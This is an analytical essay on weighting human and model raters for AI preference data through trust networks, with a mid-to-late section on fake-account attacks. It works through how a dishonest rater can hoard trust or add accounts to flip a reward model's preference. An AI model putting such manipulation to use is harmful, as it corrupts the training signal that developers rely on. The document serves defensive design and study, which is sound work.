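According to the February 2023 announcement, *EigenKarma*, volunteers were testing the system on Superlinear Prizes (a site for prize competitions), at Apart Research (an AI safety organisation), and in a few other communities. People used it through a website or a bot on the chat service Discord. A community could also agree to use its moderators' trust network for everyone, which makes the moderators the seeds and gives a single ranking. The developers ran a version like this in at least one Discord group.

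Readers of the announcement pointed out problems that would also affect raters. Several objected that liking someone's writing is different from trusting their votes. People who vote wisely but never post would get no trust, and one commenter said that most upvotes on most sites come from people who rarely post. Another did not want upvotes for an article about mathematics to indirectly support Buddhism. The developers were experimenting with "flavours" of upvote, so that readers could specify whether they trusted someone's programming or their research.

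The system also favoured prolific authors. One reader imagined upvoting 20 of 200 posts by an author they didn't trust much and all 5 posts by an author they trusted highly. EigenKarma would give the first author four times as much of that reader's trust. Using the share of posts upvoted would fix this, but it would treat 5 good posts out of 5 the same as 50 out of 50, which is stronger evidence. Another reader suggested capping how many upvotes for the same author could count.

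Someone who had hoped to improve EigenKarma later described it as largely abandoned. Its announcement had asked for $75,000 to fund the lead developer full-time for a year, and the core calculation still needed work to handle large networks. This suggests that a community may not maintain such a network for free, but it is only weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

Karma3 Labs, which was better funded, also closed. It raised money in January 2023 and used EigenTrust to rank accounts in cryptocurrency applications. Coinlive reports that Karma3 Labs' OpenRank system scored more than 10 million users before the company announced, after three and a half years, that it would shut down. Its founder, Sahil Dewan, said the team couldn't find a business model that would keep growing. OpenRank could evidently compute scores for far more people than any workforce of raters would include.

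### What an arrow between raters could mean

Raters don't download files from one another, so a developer would need some other source of arrows. The mathematics works with any source, so it will produce precise-looking scores even from arrows that have nothing to do with judgment.

The simplest way to collect trust data is to ask raters to vouch for people they trust. Vouches measure whom people know and are willing to endorse in public, which may partly reflect skill. Ruderman writes that members of the site Advogato could feel pressure to certify friends as Masters when those friends deserved only Apprentice. The site also used certificates to choose which diaries to show each reader, so people had a reason to certify entertaining writers. Somebody opened a fake account under the name "rms", the initials of the free software pioneer Richard Stallman, and 288 members certified it as a Master,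 the fourth-highest total on the site. One of them was fairly sure the account wasn't Stallman's but certified it anyway because Stallman deserved the credit.

Vouches would also be scarce among paid raters who work from home and have never met. If most of them vouch for nobody, most of the trust that reaches them goes straight back to the seeds, and the network adds little to the developer's original choice of whom to trust.

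Upvotes are easier to collect, but raters mostly choose between two answers, and a choice without an explanation gives colleagues little to upvote. The developer could ask raters to explain their choices and let colleagues upvote the explanations, but those upvotes would measure how convincing an explanation is. A fluent writer can be convincing about the wrong answer, and an expert who writes only "B has the dose wrong" may get few upvotes.

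Audits are closest to what EigenTrust was designed for. The developer gives one rater a sample of another's judgments to mark as sound or unsound. Unlike vouches, audits don't require people to know each other, so the developer can assign them at random and hide the names, which prevents friends from choosing to audit friends. Audits also make the central assumption of EigenTrust more believable, because checking a judgment about two answers takes much the same skill as making one.

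However, the counting rule would need to change, because it can favor people who are audited more often. Suppose Ann audits 20 of Ben's judgments and approves 15, then audits 4 of Cal's and approves them all. Ben gets 15 − 5 = 10 and Cal gets 4, so Ben receives 71% of Ann's trust despite his worse record. Auditing the same number of judgments from each person removes this bias, but subtraction still exaggerates differences. With 20 audits each, a rater with 90% of judgments approved gets 16, while a rater with 60% approved gets 4. A rater with half approved gets nothing, the same as someone Ann has never audited.

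What an audit measures also depends on what the auditor has to do. If the auditor only says which answer they would have chosen, the audit measures agreement, and a rater who notices an error that most people miss will do badly again. EigenTrust then improves on a simple agreement score only by giving more weight to the opinions of trusted auditors. If two groups of raters disagree on most questions, they will give each other no trust, and a seed in one group will leave the other with no weight. Having auditors read the rater's reasons, look up the facts or run the code would measure something closer to accuracy, but it takes longer. If 1,000 raters audit 100 judgments each, the developer pays for 100,000 audits, and the same money could have bought at least that many new comparisons.

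Audits are most reliable when the auditor can check the answer against something other than their own opinion. In those cases, the developer's staff could check a sample of each rater's work and set the weights without a trust network. A network would be most useful when experts can recognize good judgment but nobody can look up the answer, and there are too many raters for a few experts to check.

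## Are trusted people better judges?

Weighting raters by trust assumes that trusted people are more likely to pick the better answer and that they can recognise other good judges. Most of the evidence so far comes from language models judging one another.

### Whether trust carries over

People don't usually pass trust along as freely as EigenTrust does. *The transitivity of trust*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a friend who wants to share your secret with a friend of theirs. If you thought your friend had a 1% chance of letting you down, and trust carried over fully, you would put the risk from the friend's friend at about 2%. Most people would feel much less safe than that, perhaps because they doubt their friends' judgment of others. EigenTrust also discounts distant trust, but by the same factor however well the person passing it on judges others.

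*Why isn't trust transitive?*, a paper on cryptography, warns that if A trusts B, then B may be able to add to what A relies on. A developer who makes Ann a seed also gives weight to everyone Ann trusts, including people the developer has never assessed.

The readers who objected to *EigenKarma* were disputing the same assumption. One pointed out that someone who writes excellent posts may upvote a lot of silly memes. The author replied that the link between good writing and good voting was an open question, but strong in their own experience. They took spreading low-quality information as a sign of poor thinking and would unfollow people on Twitter for it. That habit is reasonable, but the evidence for a strong link is one person's impression, and the project published no data to test it.

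Other readers doubted that expertise in one subject carries over to another. One asked why karma earned in set theory should add weight to someone's votes on blockchain technology. The author responded by pointing to the experiment with different "flavours" of upvote, though it was still undecided whether that would be too complicated for users. For raters, a separate network for each subject would meet the objection, but each network would have less data. With ten subjects, each would have on average a tenth of the arrows, and some would probably have too few to estimate anyone's trustworthiness well.

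A third proposal was to trust people who upvote the same posts as you, which at least bases trust on how people vote rather than on what they write. A bot could exploit this by upvoting everything, which would earn it trust from everybody. Raters who must choose between two answers can't approve both, but they can still gain trust by choosing whichever answer they expect most others to prefer.

### How EigenBench works

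Chang and colleagues built EigenBench on the premise that the better a model's behaviour fits a set of values, the better it judges whether other models' behaviour fits them. However, they wrote that while kind models are probably better judges of kindness, plainspoken models may not be better judges of plainspokenness. In slides for a 2026 conference, they called the claim about kindness their key insight.

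The researchers start with a written list of criteria, called a constitution. The one for "universal kindness" has eight, including a preference for answers that seem to come from real care rather than a performance of it. Two models answer the same question, such as "What's the purpose of life?", and a third model, the judge, comments on each answer separately before choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The researchers don't tell the judge which models wrote the answers, or show the criteria to the models answering. This makes it harder for the judge to favour a particular model, though a secret word planted in the answers could still identify who wrote them. Each judge also compares the pair in both orders, and the researchers record a tie if it picks a different answer when the order changes.

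The next step turns these choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. Each model j has a list of numbers v_j describing its behaviour, and each judge i has a list u_i describing how much it cares about each aspect of that behaviour. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up gives u_i·v_j, and from this comes the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i:

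s_ij = exp(u_i·v_j)

When judge i compares models j and k, the three possible outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

j wins : k wins : tie = s_ij : s_ik : λ_i √(s_ij s_ik)

where λ_i is the judge's tendency to declare ties. If the two models are equally strong and λ_i is 1, each outcome has a probability of one third. If λ_i is 2, half of the comparisons end in a tie. The fitting procedure looks for the values of u, v and λ that make the recorded choices most probable.

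Chang and colleagues then build a trust matrix T. The entry T_ij is the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best if every model answered the same question, with ties for first place broken at random. Suppose a judge gives three models strengths of 4, 1 and 1. If the judge never declares ties, its trust in them is 67%, 17% and 17%. If it does declare ties, with λ = 1, its trust is 55%, 23% and 23%. Judges that declare ties more readily therefore spread their trust more evenly.

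The final scores t satisfy

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

so each model's score is an average of the judges' trust in it, weighted by the judges' own scores. A list of numbers that a matrix leaves unchanged in this way is called an eigenvector, which is where the "Eigen" in these names comes from. Here the random walk behind the scores becomes a rotating judgeship, in which each judge hands over to the model whose answer it likes best.

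The standard version of EigenBench has no seeds and no restart probability. Unlike the audits described earlier, it gives a model more weight for answering well, without checking whether the model judges well. To copy the method exactly, a developer would have to ask raters to write answers themselves, and give more weight to those whose answers the other raters liked.

### Two tests that leave the weighting untested

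Judgments of kindness can't be checked against an answer key, so Chang and colleagues tested their method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's choices without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking was close to the true ranking by test score, with 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of about 0.77). It placed the four weakest models correctly but was less accurate at the top, where it ranked the best model third and the third best eighth.

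The researchers point out that a random ranking would do this well only about once in 200,000 tries. The result shows that fifteen models can collectively work out which of them know the most science, but not that weighting them by trust helped, because neither the paper nor the slides includes a comparison with equal weighting. That comparison would have been easy to make, since an equal-weight score is the average of each column of T.

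The weighting probably could not have made much difference, because the published trust scores are close together. They run from 0.048 to 0.076, so the most trusted judge counted about 1.6 times as much as the least trusted. The effective number of raters is 14.8 out of 15. Replacing equal weights with these scores moves 4.5% of the total weight from some judges to others. If judges' trust in a model ranged from 4% to 10%, this shift could change the model's score by at most 0.003. Some models next to each other in the ranking differ by less than that and might switch order under equal weights, but the large differences would remain.

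The other test compared the models with seven people, some of whom had helped write the paper. Each person judged answers to about 50 questions on the eight kindness criteria, for roughly 3,000 judgments in all. The researchers calculated how each person and each model, acting as a judge, would divide one unit of trust among eight models. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their allocations. The average distance was 0.3133 between two humans and 0.3130 between a human and a model, so the researchers concluded that models agree with humans about as closely as humans agree with each other.

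The average distance between people is too low because it includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Leaving out those seven zeros raises it to about 0.366, so people appear to agree with the models more than with each other. This may only reflect noise, since each person's estimate rests on about 400 judgments, and comparing two noisy estimates inflates the distance more than comparing one with a model's. The test used each judge's separate opinions before any trust weighting, so it can't show whether the weighting works either.

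### Comparisons with equal weights

Other researchers have compared weighted and unweighted panels of models. *PRD* (2023) used a scheme much like EigenBench's, in which models compare one another's answers and each reviewer's votes count in proportion to its own win rate. The calculation then repeats with the updated win rates. In *PiCO*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested PRD against simple voting on three datasets that had human rankings of the models. They scored each ranking's disorder on a scale where 0 is best and about 1.8 means thoroughly scrambled.

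| Data | Weighted by win rate (PRD) | Majority vote | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| MT-Bench | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.34 |

The weighted version was better every time, although on AlpacaEval its lead over majority voting was about the size of the error margins. The measure is also flawed. It checks how consistent the order is within runs of three neighbouring models, so a perfectly reversed ranking would score 0 too. Still, this is closer to the missing EigenBench comparison than anything in the EigenBench paper.

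*UPME* (2025) reports a more direct test of the premise, using models that handle images as well as text. The test compared giving the most weight to the strongest models, equal weight to all models, and the most weight to the weakest. Favouring the strongest models produced the ranking closest to the human one. The researchers already had to know which models were strong, so the test supports the premise but doesn't show that a panel can identify its best judges unaided.

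The judges in these studies varied widely in ability. Ning and colleagues included GPT-3.5-Turbo alongside several much weaker open models from 2023, such as Dolly-12B, and some of those were presumably close to useless. A screened workforce of human raters should vary less. Weighting can improve accuracy less when raters are closer in skill, but it still gives up just as much of the benefit of averaging.

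There is also evidence against the premise. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to answer questions from 21 tasks and then judge whether other models' answers were correct. Models that answered well tended to judge well. Judges did far better on questions they had answered correctly. On a broad knowledge test, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91 out of 100 as a judge on those questions and 35 on the others.

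Much of that gap arose because judges lean towards approving answers. Averaged over the tasks, the 11 models marked answers correct between 11 and 22 percentage points more often than they should have. When a judge gets a question right, the other model probably did too, so approval is usually the right verdict. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was correct, the link between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was weak. When judges used their own answers as a reference, the correlation rose by 0.35 on average. Asking human raters to work out their own answer first might also help, whatever their weights are, though Lin and colleagues tested only models.

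None of these studies shows that people whose colleagues trust them are better at comparing AI answers. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by collecting vouches or audits from 100 raters, calculating their trust scores, and giving each rater 100 comparisons with known correct answers. With that many raters, a correlation of 0.3 or more between trust and accuracy would probably be distinguishable from chance. Until somebody does this, the premise is a plausible guess about human raters, with some supporting evidence from language models.

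### Reliability from the judgments themselves

A developer can also skip the trust network and estimate each rater's reliability from the comparisons, as Cao and colleagues did. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines scores from several AI judges, traces this approach to Dawid and Skene's 1979 method.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each judge the same ten pairs of answers. They all agree on three pairs. On the other seven, Ann is outvoted once, Ben twice and Cal four times. If we assume for now that the majority is correct, their reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

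Now go back to the pair where Ann disagreed. Ben and Cal preferred A, and Ann preferred B. If the raters make independent errors and neither answer was likelier to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) / (0.9/0.1) = 4 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.67

so A has only a 40% chance of being the better answer, and Ann outvotes the other two. The method repeats this for every pair, then resets each person's reliability to the average probability that their choices were right. Ann now has 0.89, Ben 0.76 and Cal 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin, so Cal's votes stop mattering. The two steps alternate until the numbers settle. Ten pairs are far too few to judge anyone in practice, and Cal may simply have had a bad day.

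The full version of Dawid and Skene's method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, which helps when, for example, a doctor misses illnesses more often than they diagnose ones that aren't there. When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, a single error rate per rater is usually enough.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI judges. It explains that once the judges' probabilities have been averaged, the ranking method can no longer tell a consistent judge from an erratic one. Its method instead learns a separate reliability value for each judge while fitting the ranking.

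*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) compares weighted and unweighted rankings using up to 18 AI judges. The weighted version did at least as well in every setup, and gained most when there were few judges or few comparisons. It also narrowed the average confidence interval from 0.211 to 0.185. However, the researchers compared each method with its own ranking on the full data, so the test measures how quickly a ranking becomes stable, not whether it is correct.

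### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

TriTrust-PBRL, the method from *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that can count a rater's choices in reverse, puts a trust value α_k for each rater k inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k (r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, a rater with α = 1 has a 73% chance of preferring A. A rater with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 has a 27% chance of preferring A, so their vote for B is evidence that A is better. The method learns the rewards and the trust values together. A rater's trust value rises when their choices agree with the current rewards and falls when they don't.

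Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't distinguish three honest raters and one saboteur from three saboteurs and one honest rater. The researchers deal with this by starting all the rewards at zero and all the raters at equal trust. The first training step is then an equal vote, and the majority sets the direction for all later steps.

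They tested this with four simulated raters and ran each mixture 200 times. The table gives the share of runs that learned the intended goal instead of its opposite.

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

In the second mixture, the reliable raters ended with an average trust of about 0.84 and the opposed one with about −0.84. The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten raters. The method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered opposed ones, did about as well as a coin toss when the two were equal in number, and failed when reliable raters were outnumbered. Raters who chose at random hardly affected this boundary. The researchers' condition of "a reliable majority" therefore means more reliable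 raters than opposed ones, even if reliable raters are less than half of the total.

TriTrust-PBRL also worked on simulated robots with three reliable raters and one opposed. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, it succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method with equal weights stayed near zero. On a running task it scored about 800, compared with at most 570 for the alternatives. The advantage shrank when the fourth rater was random rather than opposed. On a walking task with two reliable raters, two random and one opposed, a version of Dawid and Skene's method levelled off at about 850 and later fell to around 700, while TriTrust-PBRL stayed at about 950.

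A consistently opposed rater can be more useful than a random one, because reversing their choices recovers information. With 500 comparisons on the walking task, replacing one of three random raters with an opposed one raised the score from 263 to 533.

All of these raters were simulated, and the opposed ones were wrong in the same way about everything. Trust in a rater who switched between honest and reversed choices settled near zero or slightly above it. Someone who lies about only one subject would probably keep nearly full trust, as they would under any weighting based on overall accuracy.

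The method also assumes that all raters share one goal, so negative trust is risky for questions of politics or taste and safer for questions with a correct answer.

### Data, newcomers and mistaken majorities

A developer can estimate raters' reliability from their comparisons, without vouches or audits, if it records who made each choice. But the estimate requires many choices from each person. Even if the developer knew every correct answer, 100 comparisons would give an accuracy of 80% only to within about 8 percentage points. With 25 comparisons, the margin is about 16 points, too wide to tell a good rater from a mediocre one.

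Dawid and Skene's approach also needs several people to judge the same pairs, but many preference datasets have only one judgment per pair. TriTrust-PBRL can work without shared pairs because all the raters train the same reward model, so one person's choices affect the model's predictions about another's. It worked in experiments with no shared pairs, although the proof that the data determine the trust values assumes some pairs are shared. A trust network doesn't need shared pairs either, but it needs evidence of its own, and audits can cost as much as new comparisons.

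The two approaches treat newcomers differently. TriTrust-PBRL starts everyone at equal trust, so a new account influences the model until its record counts against it, whereas a newcomer to a trust network starts with no trust. A reader of *EigenKarma* on the Effective Altruism Forum called this gatekeeping, because content from people whom nobody trusts yet can't get through. An honest new rater with no contacts would have the same problem.

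A developer could combine vouches with track records. For example, they might count a trusted rater's vouch for a newcomer as 20 past comparisons, 16 of them correct. If the newcomer then gets 5 of their first 10 comparisons right, their estimated reliability is (16 + 5) / 30 = 0.70, instead of 0.50 from their own record alone. After several hundred comparisons the vouch would hardly affect the estimate, which seems right, since the newcomer's own record is better evidence by then.

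Both approaches have trouble when the majority is wrong. Reliability estimates go up when judges agree, but judges can agree because they share an error. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.609 between the scores of 12 AI judges, and warns that this measures consistency, not correctness, because the judges may share training data or systematic errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each AI judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models for a similar reason.

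Agreement is even weaker evidence of skill in matters of taste. *The Metanym Game* (2026), an AI benchmark without an answer key, uses mutual agreement to weight judges only when they are checking facts. Its designers argue that doing the same for taste would "convert alignment into authority".

Trust propagation without seeds doesn't solve this. Suppose there are three good judges and seven bad ones, and each judge trusts every member of their own group, including themselves, twice as much as every member of the other group. The EigenBench calculation gives the good judges 25% of the weight, slightly worse than the 30% they would get from an equal vote.

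The choice of seeds can change the outcome. If the walk restarts among the three good judges with a probability of 0.2, their share rises to 44%, and at 0.3 it reaches 53%, enough to outvote the other seven. If it restarts among the bad judges at 0.2, the good judges' share falls to 18%. A trust network can therefore protect a competent minority from a mistaken majority, but only if the developer already knows roughly where the competent people are. TriTrust-PBRL can't provide this protection by itself.

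TriTrust-PBRL suggests that an outside reference could be used to determine which direction is right. Trusted seeds could serve as that reference, but where some correct answers are known, it is simpler to test the finished reward model on them. If the model gets only 2 of 20 right, it has almost certainly learned the goal backwards, and reversing its sign would fix that. A short test would not catch a majority that is wrong about just one subject, unless the developer happened to include questions on that subject.

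## Fake accounts

An attacker can make the accounts they control vouch for one another in any pattern, but can't as easily get honest people to vouch for those accounts. A trust score therefore resists fake (Sybil) accounts only to the extent that it depends on whom honest people vouch for, and the methods described so far differ a lot in how much they depend on this.

### Copying the whole network

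*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that no method can resist fake accounts unless it trusts somebody in advance. Suppose an attacker copies every rater and every arrow, so that if Ann trusts Ben and Cal, fake Ann trusts fake Ben and fake Cal. No arrows connect the copy to the original. The scores add up to 1, so one of the two networks gets at least half. A method that ignores who is trusted in advance can't distinguish the copy from the original, so the fake network could be the one that gets at least half, even though the attacker has corrupted nobody and spent nothing.

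PageRank with uniform restarts fails in this way. It splits the total trust equally between the original network and each copy, so if the attacker makes nine copies, the fake accounts get 90%.

According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman had reached a similar conclusion in 2005. They proved that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil accounts, except useless ones such as giving everyone the same score. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of arrows and treats everyone alike, so it has no seeds. Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric methods, which measure trust from one person's point of view, do resist Sybil accounts. Roughly, trust must not grow as it travels along a path, and splitting one path into several must not create more trust.

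Maximum flow, the standard example, scores each person by how much trust could flow to them from the seed. Any trust that reaches Cal's fake accounts has to come through the arrows that honest people drew to Cal, so no fake account can score higher than Cal could.

Preventing fake accounts from scoring higher than their owner's honest score protects a search engine better than it protects a reward model. Seuken and Parkes (2011) point out in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* that someone promoting a website doesn't care how the fake sites that link to it are ranked. Fake accounts' scores do matter to a dishonest rater, because every account can vote. Suppose the maximum flow from Ann to Cal is 0.5, and people can claim as much trust in others as they like. Cal opens ten accounts and claims enough trust in each for all of them to score 0.5. No account scores above 0.5, but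 Cal's total across all eleven accounts is now 5.5.

For training weights, the combined trust of an attacker's fake accounts matters, and Stannat and colleagues measure attacks by this total. Advogato's flow method also limits the total, because each account it accepts uses up one unit of flow.

### Cal's attack

EigenTrust limits the total too, since all the scores add up to 1. Suppose Cal turns dishonest. Cal stops trusting Ben, opens k fake accounts and divides all of Cal's trust among them, and each fake account puts all its trust in Cal. Ann and Ben change nothing, and the restart probability is still 0.2. The table shows the combined score of Cal and the fake accounts.

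| Fake accounts | Ann is the seed | Uniform restarts |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 0.189 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.765 |
| 7 | 0.588 | 0.906 |
| 97 | 0.588 | 0.991 |

With uniform restarts, every new account gets a share of the jumps. If Cal adds k accounts, Cal's side ends up with 1 − 0.941/(3 + k) of the trust, which approaches 100% as k grows.

With Ann as the seed, the number of fakes makes no difference. If F is their combined score, the final scores satisfy

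Ann = 0.8 × Ben + 0.2

Ben = 0.4 × Ann

Cal = 0.4 × Ann + 0.8 × F

F = 0.8 × Cal

and k doesn't appear anywhere. Ann gets 0.294 and Ben 0.118, which leaves 0.588 for Cal's side.

So seeds remove the gain from adding accounts, but not the gain from hoarding trust. In the honest network, a walker who reached Cal usually went on to Ben. Now the walker goes back and forth between Cal and the fakes until the next jump. Cal needs one other account for this. If Cal dropped Ben and trusted nobody, EigenTrust would send Cal's trust back to Ann, and Cal would have only 0.222. But a friend who agreed to send the trust back to Cal would work as well as a fake account.

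The attack can reverse which answer a reward model scores higher. Suppose Ann and Ben prefer one answer and Cal prefers the other. With the honest weights, a reward model that matches the weighted vote shares scores Ann and Ben's answer 1.46 points higher. After the attack, it scores Cal's answer 0.36 points higher.

Adding one fake account raises the effective number of raters from 2.68 to 3.63, so influence appears more evenly spread. If Cal and the fake account are counted as one person, the number instead falls to 2.24, which means influence has become more concentrated.

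More frequent restarts weaken the attack. At a restart probability of 0.5, it raises the weight of Cal's side only from 0.154 to 0.286. But Ann then has 0.571 of the weight and outvotes everyone else combined, because the restarts limit Cal's hoarding mainly by letting less trust leave the seed.

### What influence should cost

Three people make a dramatic example, because Cal starts with a fifth of all the trust. Farach-Colton and colleagues have a general measure of how much an attacker can gain, which they call spam resistance. In their model, attackers can create accounts for nothing and redirect the trust of any account they control. Taking over an existing account costs something, and taking over a seed is impossible. The prices of all the accounts that aren't seeds add up to 1. A method has spam resistance σ if some set of prices guarantees, for every possible attack, that

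price paid / share of the total score gained ≥ σ

With a single seed, σ is at least the restart probability. If that probability is 0.2, an attacker who pays 1% of the total price can get at most 5% of the score. As in Cal's case, once a walker reaches a captured account, the attacker can keep it among their own accounts until its next jump, which comes after five steps on average. Hoarding can therefore multiply a captured account's score by at most about five, compared with the factor of 3.1 that Cal managed.

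The weak point is that the theorem only shows that some suitable set of prices exists, and nobody sells raters at those prices. The people whom a seed trusts directly are worth most to an attacker, so they would have to be the hardest to corrupt. Farach-Colton and colleagues suggest that a search engine could raise the price of corrupting an important site by having someone watch it. Similarly, it seems sensible for a developer to audit the raters closest to the seeds more often, but the protection would then come partly from the audits.

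Giving weight only to the seeds resists spam perfectly, but it ignores everyone else's judgment. Farach-Colton and colleagues therefore use a second measure, distortion, which compares the scores with those of a random walk that never restarts. For each person, they divide the larger of the two scores by the smaller, ignoring differences between negligible scores. The distortion is the largest of these ratios, so the best possible value is 1.

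In the honest network, a walk without restarts gives Ann 0.4, Ben 0.4 and Cal 0.2. With Ann as the seed, the distortion is 0.472/0.4, or 1.18. It can be much larger in bigger networks, because a lone seed's score is always at least the restart probability. If 1,000 raters all trusted one another equally, a fair share would be 0.001, but the seed would have at least 0.2, which is 200 times as much.

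Their remedy is to calculate a separate ranking from each of several seeds, take each person's lowest score, and rescale these scores to add up to 1. Someone who gets a bonus for being close to one seed is usually far from another, so taking the minimum removes the bonus. With Ann and Ben as seeds, the lowest scores are 0.377 for Ann, 0.340 for Ben and 0.151 for Cal. Rescaled, they become 0.435, 0.391 and 0.174, and the distortion falls to 1.15.

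The improvement is small here because everyone is close to everyone else. Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that in large networks the distortion can come close to 1. Ten randomly drawn seeds would be enough for 1,000 people, with a probability of about 99.9%, if restarts are rare and a random walk's position soon depends very little on where it started.

Restarts have to be very rare, which is a problem for this use. If a walk among 1,000 raters takes ten steps to become nearly independent of its starting point, the proof needs a restart probability below about 0.00005. At that setting, with Ann as the seed, a single fake account would give Cal's side more than 99.9% of the weight. The proof covers the worst case, so the remedy may well work with more frequent restarts. But low distortion still requires long walks, which make hoarding more effective.

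Taking the minimum doesn't stop Cal at a restart probability of 0.2 either. With Ann and Ben as seeds, Cal's side gets 0.571, compared with 0.529 if the developer averages the two rankings. The guaranteed spam resistance also falls by a factor of three times the number of seeds. Taking the minimum makes scores fairer to honest people far from a particular seed, but a developer worried about attackers would need a different defense.

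### How far one person's word can stretch

Seuken and Parkes studied a related problem, in which people do work for one another, such as sharing files, and a score keeps track of who has contributed more than they have used. Their 2011 theorem starts from four conditions that sound reasonable:

- Accounts with no connections don't affect anyone's score.
- Names don't matter.
- A good report can raise a stranger's score.
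- Lying in a report never pays.

They argued that any system meeting all four lets an attacker get unlimited work for free.

Suppose a stranger works for Cal, Cal reports it, and Ann becomes willing to work for the stranger. If Cal makes the same report about a fake account that has done nothing, Ann will work for the fake account too, because the report she sees is the same.

Stannat and colleagues found a gap in this theorem. Cal must have done some real work to earn Ann's trust, and the gain from one fake may be small compared with that work. Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding the condition that recommending more accounts doesn't reduce what each of them gets. Cal can then do the real work once and use it to support any number of fakes.

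Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, worked out how much trust can safely carry over through recommendations. If Ann's trust in Cal must extend in full to everyone Cal recommends, unlimited gains from fake accounts are unavoidable. If it only has to extend to one newcomer, a safer system is possible. Each time Ann works for someone on Cal's recommendation, her trust in Cal's recommendations shrinks, until none is left. A fake account can still get a little free work. Preventing that too would mean giving up either trust that carries over or the guarantee that no one gains by lying.

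These theorems don't prove anything directly about EigenTrust, because they are about work that people use up, and voting doesn't use up a rater's weight. But EigenTrust avoids the condition that Stannat and colleagues added, because Cal has one unit of trust to give however many accounts there are. If Cal recommends 97 fakes, each gets 1/97 of that unit.

A developer could also borrow the idea of trust that runs out. If audits showed that the accounts Cal vouched for were judging badly, the developer could give Cal's vouches less weight. That would give people a reason to vouch carefully, but it would also make them reluctant to vouch for an honest newcomer they didn't know well.

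### MeritRank

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, assume that attackers will always be able to create accounts, and try to limit what they gain. Their method reduces scores in three ways:

- **Transitivity decay** ends the walk with a fixed probability at each step, much as restarts do.
- **Connectivity decay** applies to anyone whom walks from the seed reach almost entirely through one intermediary. It multiplies that person's score by 1 − β.
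- **Epoch decay** gives less weight to old feedback.

Connectivity decay only partly counters Cal's attack. It lowers the fakes' scores because nobody can reach them except through Cal. With β = 0.5, the fakes lose half their score, but Cal's side still has 0.526 of the weight after rescaling. With β = 1, which removes the fakes, Cal still has 0.442. That is more than twice Cal's honest share, because every walk that came back from a fake had already raised Cal's own score. The rule also penalises an honest newcomer with only one voucher, who looks the same as a fake.

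Another fix is to count whether a walk ever reaches someone, not how often. Nasrulin and colleagues also test this, calling it personalised hitting time. Cal can no longer raise Cal's own score by trading trust. When walks start from Ann and the scores are rescaled to add up to 1, one fake account raises the combined score of Cal's side from 0.255 to 0.431. The increase is much smaller than under EigenTrust, but extra accounts now help again, since each gets credit for its own first visits. With 97 fakes, the combined score reaches 0.572.

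Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on about three years of forum data from MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. The network had 2,057 participants. The test was fairly hard because the attacker started among the ten most reputable members, whom the seed trusted directly, and repeated the attack every week after week 20. Transitivity decay and connectivity decay both limited the attacker's gains, and connectivity decay changed honest members' scores less.

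Epoch decay discounts old vouches so that early members don't keep their influence forever. It unexpectedly made the attack more profitable, because it favours recent feedback and an attacker can produce new accounts with recent feedback every week. A developer who tries it should check whether it also helps attackers.

### Looking for the border

Other defences try to find fake accounts and remove them. They assume that fake accounts have few links to real people, however many they have to one another. If so, a short random walk through the network that starts from a real person will rarely reach a fake account.

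*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes SybilRank, which spreads trust through mutual friendships instead of one-way arrows. Trust starts with a few users whom staff have checked, and at each step everyone divides their trust equally among their friends. If this went on long enough, each person's trust would depend only on how many friends they had, and fakes would do as well as anyone. SybilRank therefore stops early, after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. By then trust has spread fairly evenly among real users, but little of it has reached the fakes. The method then divides each user's trust by their number of friends and ranks users for staff to inspect, starting with the lowest results.

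Unlike EigenTrust, SybilRank never jumps back to the seeds, so it doesn't give a large bonus to people near them. In simulations, EigenTrust's false positive and false negative rates were at least 20% higher than SybilRank's in most attacks. Fakes that linked densely to one another did better under EigenTrust, as Cal's did, but worse under SybilRank.

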